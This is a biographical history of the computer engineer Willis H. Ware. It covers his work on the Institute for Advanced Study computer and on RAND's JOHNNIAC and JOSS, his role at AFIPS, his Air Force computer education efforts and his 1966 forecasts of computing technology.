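# Willis H. Ware: from the Institute for Advanced Study computer to computer security and privacy at RAND

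## Engineering training and the Institute for Advanced Study computer, 1937–1951

Willis Howard Ware (1920–2013) was an American electrical engineer who became an early authority on computer security and privacy. From 1946 to 1951 he helped build the computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, New Jersey, which was one of the first stored-program computers and whose design many other groups copied. After working briefly in the aircraft industry, he spent the rest of his career at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization in Santa Monica, California. There he led an early Pentagon study of computer security, and in the 1970s he chaired a federal committee whose recommendations Congress partly adopted in the Privacy Act of 1974. In The Tech's obituary, *Willis H. Ware, computer engineer, dies*, the privacy advocate Marc Rotenberg credited him with having "laid the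 foundation for modern privacy law".

### From the Moore School to wartime radar

As a boy, Ware built simple radios, using his mother's loaf pans as chassis. In *Willis H. Ware*, a 2011 interview with David Walden, he credited his choice of career mostly to George Meyers, his high-school mathematics teacher. Meyers kept promising pupils after school to drill them on problems, and persuaded them to apply for engineering scholarships at the University of Pennsylvania. Ware won one in 1937 and commuted daily to the university's Moore School of Electrical Engineering. He graduated in 1941 with the school's Atwater Kent Prize, which the IEEE Computer Society's *Willis Howard Ware* lists among his honors.

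The Moore School later became famous for ENIAC, the wartime electronic computer that John Mauchly and Presper Eckert designed there. Eckert was Ware's classmate, but Ware did not learn computing from him. Mauchly joined the faculty after Ware had graduated. Ware told Walden that during his student years, "if there were any computer events, they were well hidden".

Ware next went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on a fellowship from Tau Beta Pi, the engineering honor society. He chose communications over electric power and received his master's degree in 1942. He then joined Hazeltine, an electronics company on Long Island, and worked on classified military equipment until 1946. Much of this work concerned radar and IFF ("identification, friend or foe"), a system in which an aircraft answers a radio challenge to show which side it is on.

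Both technologies depend on very short pulses, and Ware recalled signals lasting about ten microseconds (millionths of a second). The oscilloscopes of the day swept their trace across the screen continuously, which suits a steady repeating wave but not a brief pulse. Pulse work needed a sweep that started when the pulse arrived, and amplifiers with a bandwidth of several megahertz, because a narrower bandwidth would blur the pulse's edges. At the Moore School, by contrast, students had recorded signals with galvanometers that reflected a beam of light onto film.

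Designing computer circuits required the same skills. In the finished Princeton machine, a carry took eight to ten microseconds to pass through the adder's forty stages, and the memory had a 24-microsecond cycle. An engineer who could already generate, amplify and display signals on this timescale had a head start over one trained on radio or power equipment. George Dyson, a historian of the project, told The Tech that this wartime experience was essential to Ware's design work.

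Accounts differ on how Ware got to Princeton. According to The Tech and a memorial in the Princeton Alumni Weekly, the mathematician John von Neumann recruited him because of his work at Hazeltine. By Ware's own account, he heard in 1946 that von Neumann was starting a computer project, applied, and accepted an offer. His account deserves more weight because it is first-hand and less flattering to him. His radar experience could explain the offer even if von Neumann did not seek him out.

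The job included free tuition at Princeton University's graduate school, so Ware could study for a doctorate while earning a salary. The Institute was separate from the university, although Michael Rich (2015) treated it as part of the university in the National Academy of Engineering tribute *Willis H. Ware*.

### The machine the team set out to build

Ware arrived around July 1946 and joined a small group under the engineer Julian Bigelow. The group started from *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument*, a June 1946 paper by Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann that Ware called the project's "bible".

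The paper described a stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data. Setting up a new problem on ENIAC had meant replugging cables and resetting switches. Burks and colleagues proposed to write each instruction as a number, so a new task would require only changing the memory's contents. The machine would normally take its instructions in order, from place *n* and then *n* + 1. A "conditional transfer" instruction would let it jump to another place if a given number was positive, so its results could determine which of two courses it followed.

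Because instructions are numbers, a program can also do arithmetic on them. Suppose an instruction adds the contents of place 100 to a running total. If the program adds one to the address inside that instruction, the instruction will next add the contents of place 101. A short loop can then add up a list of any length that fits in the memory.

The machine handled all forty binary digits (bits) of a word in parallel, rather than one after another. Forty bits give a precision of about twelve decimal digits. A word could hold either one number or two twenty-bit instructions, and in the finished machine each instruction consisted of a ten-bit operation code and a ten-bit address.

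Ware also described the computer as unclocked. In most digital machines, a central clock controls the timing of every operation. In the Princeton machine, the completion of one step triggered the next, so the arithmetic ran as fast as the circuits allowed. The memory was an exception. Gerald Estrin (1953) explained in *The Electronic Computer at the Institute for Advanced Study* that it ran on its own clock and exchanged signals with the unclocked part when it accepted a request and when it finished one.

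The designers left out floating-point hardware, which stores an exponent with each number to keep track of the position of the point automatically. Burks and colleagues argued that exponents would take up memory that could otherwise hold more digits and would complicate the circuits. Instead, the mathematician had to scale every problem so that its numbers stayed between −1 and 1. Burks and colleagues accepted that scaling took human time, but thought it a very small part of the work of preparing an interesting problem.

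### The Williams-tube memory

The 1946 plan called for a memory of 4,096 words in forty Selectrons, storage tubes that the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) was developing. The Selectron fell behind schedule, so the team turned to the Williams tube, a cathode-ray-tube store invented by the British engineer F. C. Williams, whom Bigelow visited in England. In *Universal High-Speed Digital Computers*, Williams, Kilburn and Tootill described a small experimental machine of their own and noted that working computers had already been built around the cathode-ray-tube store.

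A Williams tube is an ordinary cathode-ray tube, like those in oscilloscopes, used as memory. Its electron beam can strike any of a grid of spots on the phosphor coating inside the screen. The beam knocks out more electrons than it delivers, leaving the spot with a small positive charge. If the beam then moves slightly to one side before switching off, electrons from the neighboring area fall back and cancel most of that charge. The charged and mostly discharged states represent the two values of a bit.

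To read a bit, the circuits aim the beam at the spot again. The change in charge induces a brief voltage in a metal plate on the outside of the screen, and the sign of that voltage shows which value the spot held. Reading disturbs the charge, so the circuits must write the value back.

The charge also leaks away on its own, so whenever the Princeton memory was idle, it read and rewrote its spots in sequence. At 24 microseconds a spot, a full round of 1,024 spots took about 25 milliseconds. Heavy use of one spot could also spoil its neighbors. By Estrin's figures, a program could use a single spot only about thirty times before the machine had to refresh the spots around it.

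Each tube held a grid of 32 × 32 spots, or 1,024 bits, and each of the forty tubes supplied one bit of every word. The whole memory therefore held 40,960 bits, or 5,120 bytes, a quarter of the capacity planned in 1946.

### What Ware did himself

Ware told Walden that he designed and built special oscilloscopes, other test gear, pulse generators and an experimental output device. This work was similar to his work at Hazeltine. He also said he shared responsibility for the Williams-tube memory.

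Estrin credited the memory to Bigelow and James Pomerene, another of the engineers, and did not mention Ware. An earlier interview by Nancy Stern (1981), *An Interview with Willis H. Ware*, helps reconcile the two accounts. Ware recalled that Pomerene had started the work and carried out the first experiments, and that he "sort of tuned in with him" when they came to the main design. This suggests that Ware contributed to the memory but did not originate it.

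The project's own publications confirm that Ware was a central member of the group but do not establish who did what. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Electronic Computer Project* page lists him as a co-author of all five interim progress reports from January 1947 to January 1949 and of a 1948 report on a magnetic-drum memory. The co-authors' names are in roughly alphabetical order, which does not indicate how much each person contributed.

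### The ten-stage counter

The part of the machine most closely associated with Ware is its ten-stage binary counter. It was the subject of his doctorate in electrical engineering, which he received from Princeton University in 1951, and of a paper he published from RAND in 1953.

A binary counter is a row of stages, each holding a 0 or a 1. The first stage changes at every incoming pulse. Each later stage changes only when the stage before it goes from 1 back to 0, as the tens wheel of a mileage counter moves when the units wheel passes from 9 to 0. The count runs as follows, with the first stage on the right.

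| Pulses received | Reading | Stages that changed at the last pulse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0000000000 | none |
| 1 | 0000000001 | first |
| 2 | 0000000010 | first and second |
| 3 | 0000000011 | first |
| 4 | 0000000100 | first, second and third |
| 1,023 | 1111111111 | first |
| 1,024 | 0000000000 | all ten |

The counter's ten two-valued stages give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different readings, one for each word in the memory, before it starts again from zero. The finished machine had an address counter that stepped through the memory one place at a time to refresh the spots and to fetch the next pair of instructions. Ware's "master counter" was presumably this unit or its forerunner.

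Such a counter is difficult to build because a stage has to switch to the opposite of its present value, so something must preserve the old value while the new one replaces it. Designers commonly used a short-lived store, such as the charge on a capacitor, which works only if the change finishes before the charge fades. In *The Logical Principles of a New Kind of Binary Counter*, Ware (1953) replaced this store with a second full set of storage elements that could hold their values indefinitely. He called the two sets the "true" rank and the "false" rank, and derived the rules for the numbers that appear in each.

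A stage with two ranks can count in two steps. Suppose both elements hold 0. When the incoming signal rises, the false element takes the opposite of the true one and becomes 1. When the signal falls, the true element copies the false one and also becomes 1. The next signal returns both to 0 in the same way. The true element thus changes once for each complete signal, and its rise and fall can serve as the signal for the next stage. One of the two elements is always holding steady, so the count is not lost however slowly the signal changes.

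This suited an unclocked machine, in which nobody could predict how long a step would last. It also followed Bigelow's requirement, applied throughout the computer, that the logic of the circuits not depend on the shape of the signals. The machine's shifting registers, which moved a number one place left or right, also used two ranks. Estrin (1952) wrote in *A Description of the Electronic Computer at the Institute for Advanced Studies* that the information in those registers was never purely "in transit".

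The basic idea was therefore plausibly Bigelow's. Marcel Golay (1957), in *The Logic of Bidirectional Binary Counters*, described counters of this type as "conceived by Bigelow, disclosed by Ware", and extended by a third engineer, Brown. Golay was a consultant to Philco and not a member of the Princeton group, so his attribution is not conclusive. If he was right, Ware's contribution was to work the idea out as a design, analyze its logic and publish it.

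Golay also found a weakness in Ware's version, in which a single element of one stage controlled both moves of the next. If both moves became possible at once while that element was changing, the two ranks could keep switching each other. Ware's counter avoided this only if each stage's input passed through an intermediate state that blocked both moves, and Ware had not specified one. Golay showed how to supply that state by borrowing part of Brown's circuit, in which both elements of the preceding stage controlled the moves.

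### Life at the Institute, and departure

The Institute existed for theoretical work, and von Neumann had to obtain special permission to build anything there. Ware told Stern that the engineers were "fifth class citizens", with quarters in the second basement. At social gatherings, other guests introduced themselves as mathematicians or physicists, and anyone who said he was an engineer was marked as an outcast. Ware attributed this to "professional snobbery", though he added that the people he talked to were often visitors rather than permanent faculty. He believed the Institute had taken on the project only because of von Neumann.

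Von Neumann was friendly but not often present. He came down to see how things were going, and the engineers updated him. Ware told Walden that the relationship was collegial and estimated the contact at perhaps a few hours a month. Ware worked from von Neumann's plan, and in that sense later descriptions of him as having built a computer with von Neumann are true, but his daily colleagues were Bigelow, Pomerene and the other engineers.

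With his degree nearly finished, Ware looked for work at a radio engineers' meeting in New York in March 1951. North American Aviation, an aircraft company in Los Angeles, offered him 25 percent more pay than RCA's Princeton laboratories did. He moved to California with his wife and small daughter that August.

The computer was just coming into use. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Finding Aid for Director's Office* dates the first calculations to the summer of 1951 and the machine's completion to January 1952. Estrin's 1952 paper dates the first major problem to the beginning of that year, and his 1953 paper counts the machine as in operation from June 1952. Ware may have seen some of the early calculations, but he left before regular service began. His former colleagues spent much of the first year of operation strengthening the machine's weak points. Most of the useful computing time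 went to simplified atmospheric models from a group led by the meteorologist Jule Charney.

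## JOHNNIAC and computer science at RAND

### From North American Aviation to RAND

Ware joined North American Aviation expecting to be a bench engineer on electronic projects, with no idea that the work might involve computers. He told Walden that when he reached Los Angeles in 1951, he could not find a computer there. The big aircraft companies used punched-card machines for administration, and two or three sites had analog machines for simulating aircraft. Ware spent six months trying to fit into the company's culture and was unhappy there.

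RAND, meanwhile, had decided to build its own version of the Princeton computer. Bill Gunning, the engineer in charge, had often visited the Institute to follow the work, and Ware had privately arranged to send RAND photographs of it. In California, the two men met again at a local computer group on the campus of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA).

Then Gunning broke his leg skiing. Ware recalled in his memoir, *RAND and the Information Evolution* (2008), that the accident made Gunning's superior, George Brown, realize that the whole project depended on one man. Ware had five years' experience with the original machine and was working twenty miles away. RAND hired him, and he moved his family to Santa Monica in May 1952.

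### The UCLA course

Ware also began teaching evening classes at UCLA Extension. It already offered a course on designing computers with Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false, but none that covered the whole field. Ware proposed a one-semester course, three hours a week, on components, logical design, programming and complete systems. The IEEE Computer Society says the course began in 1952 and counts it among the first computing courses anywhere.

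There were no textbooks, so Ware wrote lecture notes week by week for a first class of about 25. The notes grew into *Digital Computer Technology and Design*, which Wiley published in two volumes in 1963. The first volume covers fundamentals and programming, and the second covers hardware and systems.

Enrollment rose until the class barely fit into a hall that held about 300, then settled at around 50 once UCLA had its own daytime courses. About half the students were older people from local companies. Ware taught the course for about 12 years.

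### Why RAND built a computer

In the early 1950s, RAND did much of its calculation on IBM's Card Programmed Calculator, which read one program step from each punched card. Paul Armer, who ran the computing department, said in a Computer Museum History Center talk, *Building Computers in 1953* (1998), that UCLA's SWAC computer could do in one minute what took the card calculator about eight hours. But the SWAC failed so often that RAND's programmers copied its memory every minute so they could restart from the last copy.

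RAND wanted that speed without the breakdowns. Brown, Gunning and John Williams, the head of mathematics, toured the country to see what they could buy or copy. IBM declined to build them a machine, and Gunning found most of the other designs "too whimsical". They chose the Princeton design, with a budget of $150,000, a two-year schedule and a goal of making the new machine at least ten times as reliable as the original.

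They named it JOHNNIAC after John von Neumann, a RAND consultant, who objected. By Ware's account, Williams told him that hundreds of things already bore his name and that he should accept the honor.

### Instructions and memory

JOHNNIAC kept the Princeton machine's 40-bit word, with two 20-bit instructions in each. An instruction used only 19 of its 20 bits, twelve for the address (enough for 2¹² = 4,096 memory locations) and seven for the operation.

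Mort Bernstein, a RAND programmer, later persuaded the engineers to use the spare bits for indirect addressing, in which an instruction gives the location of a number's address instead of the location of the number itself. After the change, none of Cliff Shaw's software would run, because Shaw, another programmer, had been using the same bits as markers to save memory. The engineers added a switch to turn the new feature off.

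RAND chose the Selectron for JOHNNIAC's first memory. The Princeton group had planned to use this RCA storage tube but gave it up. Each tube held 256 bits on small metal eyelets, and each eyelet could rest at either of two stable voltages. Voltages on a lattice of metal bars let electrons through to one eyelet at a time, so the machine selected a bit by switching, whereas a Williams tube had to steer its beam back to exactly the right spot. Gunning estimated that the Selectron also gave about a thousand times as much energy as a Williams tube when read. He recalled that switching on the room lights could cause an error in a computer with Williams tubes.

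Sources disagree about how much the Selectron memory held. Ware told Walden it held 256 words. The lightly changed version of his 1966 talk "JOHNNIAC Eulogy" in his memoir doesn't state a capacity, but a photograph caption there also gives 256 words. The Computer History Museum's *Johnniac Selectron Tube* page lists forty tubes and 256 words, but the museum's photograph page, *JOHNNIAC in operation*, lists eighty tubes and 512 words.

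A June 1953 memorandum by Williams, which Gruenberger reprinted in *History of the JOHNNIAC*, explains both figures. RAND had planned a double bank of eighty tubes, but by 1953 Williams was worried about replacements because RCA was making few Selectrons and nobody knew how long they would last. He wrote that RAND might put JOHNNIAC on "a reduced diet" of forty tubes. RAND probably planned the larger memory but used the smaller one.

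In 1953, RAND also ordered a magnetic-core memory from International Telemeter, which belonged to Paramount Pictures. A core is a tiny magnetic ring that stores a bit in the direction of its magnetization. The new memory held 4,096 words and went into service in 1955. The table shows how this affected programmers, who had to fit both instructions and data into the same memory.

| Memory | Words | Instructions, with no data | Instructions, alongside 200 numbers |
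|---|---|---|---|
| Forty Selectrons | 256 | 512 | 112 |
| Eighty Selectrons (planned) | 512 | 1,024 | 624 |
| Magnetic cores | 4,096 | 8,192 | 7,792 |

The core memory could hold sixteen times as many instructions as the forty Selectrons it replaced. The practical gain was much larger for a program that also had to store a few hundred numbers. Ware told Walden that the machine had been of limited use before the change.

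Ware described JOHNNIAC's core memory as the first commercially available one and, for a short while, the largest in operation. The claim about size depends on word length. With 40-bit words, JOHNNIAC's memory held 163,840 bits, while one with the same number of 36-bit words would have held 147,456.

### Reliability and other firsts

In his eulogy, Ware dated JOHNNIAC's first calculations to the first half of 1953. This is probably too early, because according to Williams's memorandum, the engineers were only starting to test "Junior", a ten-bit trial slice of the machine, on June 12 of that year. The Computer Museum History Center dates the full machine's first run to March 1954, which fits the memorandum better.

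Ware told Walden that JOHNNIAC could run for hundreds of hours without an error. Armer, using figures from Gunning, put the average time between failures at more than 100 hours by early 1956. Bernstein recalled that the IBM 701 in the next room ran for about 30 minutes between failures. By Armer's and Bernstein's figures, JOHNNIAC was some 200 times as reliable. Part of the difference came from the memories, since the 701 used Williams tubes and JOHNNIAC had core memory by then.

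The rest came largely from careful treatment of the parts, a practice Ware brought from Princeton. The engineers there had run vacuum tubes below their rated heater voltage and at half the heat the handbooks allowed. They had also designed each circuit to work even if every component drifted by 10 percent in the worst combination of directions. Gunning's team also made JOHNNIAC easier to repair by using plug-in connectors where the Princeton engineers had soldered wires, and they could test groups of tubes for signs of failure while the machine was running.

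One of Gunning's improvements let an operator see and set the state of any storage element from the console. His team ran about 3,000 wires to the console to do this. The wires disturbed the circuits, so the engineers put small neon tubes, which pass current only above a certain voltage, in line with them. They used the same tubes to connect the card equipment. Some time later, the payroll program began to fail at night but worked perfectly whenever anyone investigated. The night operator had been turning off the lights, and the neon tubes needed a little light to conduct reliably. The staff fixed this by installing fluorescent lamps inside the machine.

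According to the Computer History Museum's *JOHNNIAC* page, the machine had run for 51,349 hours when RAND retired it. That averages eleven or twelve hours a day over its service life.

Ware also claimed that JOHNNIAC had the first rotating-drum printer. An outside company, Anderson-Nichols, built such a printer for the machine, although Ware said that RAND did some of the design. He told Walden the printer was 126 columns wide, but a caption in his memoir gives 140, and Bernstein remembered 144.

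### Ware's part and Gunning's

Gunning was the project engineer. He helped choose the design, prepared by working three days a week on the SWAC, and ran the construction until he left RAND in 1954. Ware called him the "chief engineer" of JOHNNIAC's construction.

Ware said he started on the project as a bench engineer. He helped design and build parts of the machine, and he negotiated and supervised outside contracts. He also worked on the cooling system and designed the machine room's raised floor. His most important contribution may have been the knowledge and detailed designs he brought from Princeton. He said that because of them, the main part of the machine needed little new electronic design.

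Later accounts give Ware a larger role. The program for the 1998 talk credited him with designing JOHNNIAC and leading its development, and the IEEE Computer Society says he took charge of it. This could be true of the period after Gunning left, but it does not fit the early construction. Robert Patrick, a longtime RAND consultant, recalled that Ware froze the design once the core memory was installed and moved on to other subjects. He cannot have frozen it completely, because Bernstein described almost continuous changes until about 1963, including replacing about half the logic with transistors.

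The IEEE Computer Society gave Ware its Computer Pioneer Award in 1993. The 1998 program dated the award to 1994 and attributed it to his work on JOHNNIAC.

### JOSS

By the late 1950s, rented IBM machines did most of RAND's computing. Time on them cost about $300 an hour, whereas RAND had already paid for JOHNNIAC and did not charge for its use. Researchers could therefore use it for long experiments. In November 1960, Shaw proposed devoting JOHNNIAC full time to people who were not programmers. A scientist with a small numerical problem would type it on an electric typewriter connected to the computer and get the answer there.

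The result was JOSS, the JOHNNIAC Open-Shop System, an early example of time-sharing. Time-sharing lets many people at separate terminals use one computer at once by switching rapidly among them. It works because people spend most of a session reading, thinking or typing, and need the processor only in short bursts.

JOHNNIAC's core memory could hold only the most frequently used parts of JOSS and one user's work at a time. JOSS kept the other users' work on a magnetic drum, a slower rotating store. When a user finished typing a line, separate equipment held it until the computer was ready. JOSS then copied the previous user's work to the drum, read in the next user's and carried out the instruction. By Shaw's figures, each swap took about half a second. If all ten users needed the computer at once, the swaps alone would take about five seconds per round.

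Shaw gave the number of consoles as ten in a 1964 paper, part of which Ware reprinted in his memoir. Ware remembered 12 users when he spoke to Walden, and the figure in the program for the 1998 talk was "several dozen". Shaw's number is the most reliable, since he wrote while the system was in daily use. A second version of the system, on a newer computer, served 32 terminals.

Shaw also made the language easy for beginners. Users could put a condition at the end of a command, as people usually do in English. The arithmetic was decimal, and squaring the square root of 2 gave exactly 2, whereas many systems of the time would have given 1.99999.

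Ware credited the design and every line of the program to Shaw, who refused all help. Two engineers, Tom Ellis and Mal Davis, designed the equipment that connected the typewriters. Ware's role was managerial, as he was in charge of the department's engineering side at the time. Sharing one machine among several people created a security risk, which he took up later in the decade.

RAND retired JOHNNIAC in February 1966. A mock obituary from RAND dated its end to February 11, and Ware delivered a eulogy at a ceremony on February 18. Shaw had programmed JOSS to count down sixty seconds and stop the machine, and Gunning came back to disconnect the power.

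### Head of the department

As the department grew, RAND separated its engineering from its programming and computing services. Ware took over the engineering side as an associate head under Armer. Ware told Walden that Armer then decided he had had enough of management, and that the two men exchanged jobs. Armer called the exchange "the hat trick".

Neither man gave an exact date for the change, but the organization charts in Ware's memoir narrow it down. On May 1, 1962, Armer was head and Ware was associate head. By March 1964, Ware was head of what was now the Computer Sciences Department, with Armer as his associate. The last chart, dated January 4, 1971, still lists Ware as head.

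As head, Ware divided his time roughly equally between management, outside committees and engineering. Frank Collbohm, RAND's president, gave him considerable freedom to do so, telling him to go ahead with anything in the best interests of the Air Force.

Some of the department's best-known work began before Ware took over. From the mid-1950s, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Shaw used JOHNNIAC, which Ware had helped build, for early research in artificial intelligence, including programs that proved theorems and played chess. They developed list-processing languages, in which each item in a list stores the address of the next, so a program can insert an item without moving all the others.

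The RAND Tablet was a flat surface on which a user could write or draw with a pen to enter input into a computer. Bernstein credited the invention to Ellis, who tested the idea on JOHNNIAC. Ellis worked in a group under Keith Uncapher, in the department that Ware helped run and then headed.

Paul Baran, who had taken Ware's UCLA course, worked in the same group. In the early 1960s, he looked for a way to keep military communications working after a nuclear attack. He proposed cutting messages into short blocks, each carrying its own address, and having a network's switching points send each block along any route still open. This became known as packet switching, which the internet later relied on.

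Ware's role was to support Baran. He visited Baran's office to ask whether he needed anything, and sometimes sat in when Baran presented the idea to senior people from the telephone company AT&T, who were not persuaded. Baran later thanked him and several other colleagues for "continuing strong support". Ware understood why the Air Force needed a network that could survive an attack, but he admitted to Walden that he "did not envision packet digital communication taking over the world". He thought Baran did, and possibly Uncapher too.

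Ware formally retired from RAND in 1992, after forty years, but continued to work there as a consultant.

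## Professional societies, Air Force advice and forecasts

Ware's work outside RAND began in professional societies, soon after he reached California. Three societies claimed the new field of computing. The Institute of Radio Engineers (IRE) and the American Institute of Electrical Engineers each had a computer subgroup interested mostly in hardware, and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) represented programmers.

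The rival societies shared one activity, the Joint Computer Conferences, which met twice a year, once in the East and once in the West. Ware told Walden that a standing committee of twelve, the National Joint Computer Committee, existed only to organize and run them. Each society filled four of its seats.

Ware rose through the radio engineers' computer group. According to the IEEE Computer Society's profile of him, he was treasurer of the Los Angeles chapter in 1953–54, its chair the following year, national vice chair in 1957–58 and national chair in 1958–59. He also managed the finances of the 1957 Western Joint Computer Conference and chaired the 1958 conference. By 1959 he held one of the IRE's four seats on the joint committee.

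### The 1959 visit to the Soviet Union

American and Soviet computer specialists exchanged visits in April and May 1959, after negotiations that Zaitzeff and Astrahan (1959) described in *Russian Visit to U. S. Computers*. The joint committee organized the American delegation of eight, which spent two weeks in the Soviet Union. Two of its members, Ware and Paul Armer, came from RAND, and Armer represented the ACM.

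Ware edited the group's report, *Soviet Computer Technology—1959* (1960), which filled 49 pages of the IRE's computer journal. It covers particular machines, computing centers, circuits and the training of specialists, and an appendix lists the instructions of two Soviet computers, the Ural-1 and Ural-2. The journal's index names Ware as sole author, but Zaitzeff and Astrahan had announced it as a joint article with Ware as editor.

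RAND then began translating Soviet publications on computing. In *Soviet Cybernetics Technology*, Ware and Holland (1963) warned readers not to rely on any single publication, because Soviet articles about the same machine often conflicted. One article in their collection, on the BESM-II computer, contradicted most of the information about that machine in other sources. Ware and Holland recommended the 1959 report because the delegation had seen several of the machines firsthand.

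### From joint committee to federation

By then, the joint committee was under pressure to change. Isaac Auerbach, an American computer engineer, was helping to plan an international federation of computing societies, which became IFIP. In an account published by IFIP (2026), he explained that UNESCO would start international computing conferences but not continue them. From June 1958, he and other UNESCO advisers therefore met after hours to design an organization to continue them. To join, the United States needed a national body. Other American societies also wanted a part in the Joint Computer Conferences, but the committee had no way to admit them.

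On May 10, 1961, the three societies created the American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS) to solve both problems. In his welcome to the first conference AFIPS sponsored, Ware (1961, *AFIPS '61 (Eastern)*) called it "a society of societies" that could accept new members, and said that several had already applied. AFIPS also represented the United States in the international federation and contributed the American share of its funds.

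Ware and the IEEE Computer Society both call him AFIPS's first president, while his RAND colleague Robert Patrick recalled that he "chaired" it. "President" is the better-attested title, and both descriptions probably refer to the same office. According to SNAC's *American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS)*, a Governing Board ran the federation, and Ware wrote his 1961 welcome on the board's behalf.

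In February 1961, the trade magazine Datamation identified Morris Rubinoff as chairman of the old committee, so Ware did not simply carry its leadership over to AFIPS. Ware served two terms at AFIPS but did not say when they ended. If each lasted a year, he left in 1963, when AFIPS gave him its Distinguished Service Award.

AFIPS merged the two conferences into one annual meeting in 1973, held the last one in 1987 and dissolved in 1990. Another SNAC entry attributes the end of the conferences to the federation's finances, but Ware blamed quarrels among the members. The ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, which succeeded the older engineering groups, had each grown large enough to want its own national meeting.

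The two explanations are compatible. Patrick recalled that AFIPS ran big conferences to pay for its other work, so it depended on events that its two largest members no longer needed. Those two societies formed a new federation in 1991 to represent the country abroad, and closed it after the international body admitted each of them separately in 1999.

### Teaching generals about computers

Ware told Walden that RAND was the Air Force's "outside-insider". Its staff were on first-name terms with senior officers and could visit their projects, but they had no equipment to sell. Around 1960, they watched the Air Force buy large computer systems that its commanders did not understand. Ware wrote in his memoir that failures significantly outnumbered successes.

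One of these projects was 465L, a new command-and-control system for the Strategic Air Command, which ran the country's nuclear bombers and missiles. General K. K. Compton, who was in charge of the project, told visitors from RAND that he had trouble making himself understood, by his own commander according to the memoir, but by the contractor's team according to the interview with Walden.

Ware, Patrick and their colleague Pat Haverty responded with a short course, which they planned in a rented motel room in Los Angeles. The command's senior officers came to Santa Monica for two and a half days of lectures on how computers worked, what software was, and what the specialists' terms meant. The lectures were meant to prepare the officers to ask their staff and contractors the right questions. The course ended with a "graduation dinner" at a local restaurant.

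The RAND group then offered a similar course in Washington. It became the Department of Defense Computer Institute, which the department announced on March 16, 1964. The Navy hosted the institute at the Washington Navy Yard, and at first only generals and admirals could attend. Patrick served as acting director, and about a dozen civilians lectured, on loan from organizations including RAND, IBM and several defense agencies. They repeated the week-long course several times before a permanent staff took over. The institute later became part of the curriculum at the National Defense University.

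Patrick credited Ware with having "pushed through" the institute, but Ware described it in his memoir as the work of a team. Ware also wrote that Curtis LeMay established the institute while chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but LeMay never held that post. He was the Air Force's chief of staff, so his role in founding an institute for the whole Defense Department is uncertain.

### A career path for computer officers

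The course helped commanders who were already in office. Ware and Patrick also wanted the Air Force to develop officers who would know computing before they reached high rank, but its personnel system made this difficult. Each officer's record included a code for his skills and experience, but there was no code for computing. Computer skills were scarce, yet the Air Force routinely assigned officers who had them to unrelated jobs or to running small machines at remote bases. Many younger officers concluded that they would have to leave the service to make a career in computing.

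In such cases, RAND could send a formal recommendation to the chief of staff, and the Air Force then had to state what it would do and why. RAND vetted these documents strictly and issued only a few. In the fall of 1965, it issued "Identifying and Training Computer Personnel to Meet USAF Needs", which proposed a set of computer specialties and a progression through the ranks. At briefings, the group used a Styrofoam pyramid, carried in a fitted case, to show how officers could rise from basic specialties to senior posts.

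The Air Force adopted the codes, which became known as the 51xx series. The recommendation was mainly Patrick's work. He built the case over several months, while Ware coached him and helped him get it through RAND and the Air Force. Patrick wrote that he "could not have done it without him".

Ware's advice did not always succeed. Patrick also worked on a team under Ware that tried to rescue an Air Force logistics system, a software project he compared in size to IBM's main operating system of the 1960s. The project failed, and the Air Force kept reviving it under new names until Congress gave it its own budget line to cancel it.

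Ware also sat on the scientific advisory boards of the Air Force and the National Security Agency. The Air Force gave him its Exceptional Civilian Service Medal in 1979. At RAND, he worked on Air Force studies and rose to deputy vice president for Project RAND, the Air Force research program, according to RAND's *Willis Ware, Computer Pioneer, Helped Build Early Machines*.

### The forecast of 1965–66

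In November 1965, Ware described the future of computing to RAND's trustees and a group of Air Force advisers. He published the talk in March 1966 as *Future Computer Technology and Its Impact*.

He argued that computers can process anything people can encode in symbols, including language and pictures. They can also run models, which are sets of mathematical relations that imitate a real system, so people can experiment on the model instead of the system. He expected hardware to become small, fast and cheap, and programming to become easy enough for people to use a computer the way they drive a car, without understanding the engine.

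For the hardware, Ware used trend charts that Armer had drawn up. These compared the decade to 1965 with the decade to come.

| Measure | Change, 1955–1965 | Expected change, 1965–1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of processor and memory | 10 times smaller | 1,000 times smaller |
| Cost of a million operations | 300 times lower | 300 times lower |
| Speed of a machine | 200 times faster | 200 times faster |
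| All US computers together | 400 times more capacity | 400 times more, or 20 on a cautious view |

The forecasts for cost and speed simply extended the trends of the previous ten years over the next ten. The forecast for size assumed that computers would start shrinking much faster, because manufacturers were just beginning to put whole circuits on single pieces of silicon. Ware could already show a machine built this way that weighed about 50 pounds and ran ten times as fast as JOHNNIAC, which weighed 5,000 pounds.

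Some of Ware's arithmetic was rough. He wrote that the cost of computing would fall to less than 1/200,000 of its 1955 level by 1975, but two successive reductions by a factor of 300 give 1/90,000. He also expected machines to reach about a billion operations per second by the mid-1970s. All the computers in the country together performed 200 million additions per second in 1965, so the optimistic forecast for 1975 came to 80 billion, which eighty machines at the predicted speed could have supplied. The speed chart must therefore describe the fastest computers, not typical ones.

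The forecast was too high even for the fastest computers. The Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of 1976, peaked at about 160 million operations per second. Ware was more accurate about circuits, expecting the number of components per square inch to rise from 3,000 to 200,000 by the early 1970s. Intel's 4004 processor of 1971 had about 2,300 transistors on 12 square millimeters of silicon, or roughly 124,000 per square inch.

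### Possibilities for 1984

Ware then looked ahead to the mid-1980s, "perhaps the Orwellian year of 1984". He told his audience that he was "not making predictions" but suggesting what computers could make possible, since politics, economics and investment would decide what happened. But on the page before, he had hoped that "my predictions" now had a credible basis, and he wrote most of the forecasts with a plain "will".

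He expected most homes to have either a small computer or a terminal connected to a large one, which the family would treat as another appliance. A student's own machine might be the size of a small cereal box. The Associated Press obituary, *Willis Ware, early computer pioneer, dead at 93* (2013), credited him with foreseeing the importance of personal computers. Home computers did become common, but later than he predicted. About 8 percent of American households had one in 1984, and the share did not reach half until around 2000.

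He also expected communications networks to become entirely digital, with one broadband cable carrying voice, video and data to each home. Computers would remove redundancy from a signal to shorten it, then add some back in a controlled form so that the receiver could correct errors. They would also encrypt every transmission, giving everyone private communication. All of this became common, but decades after 1984, and encryption is still not universal.

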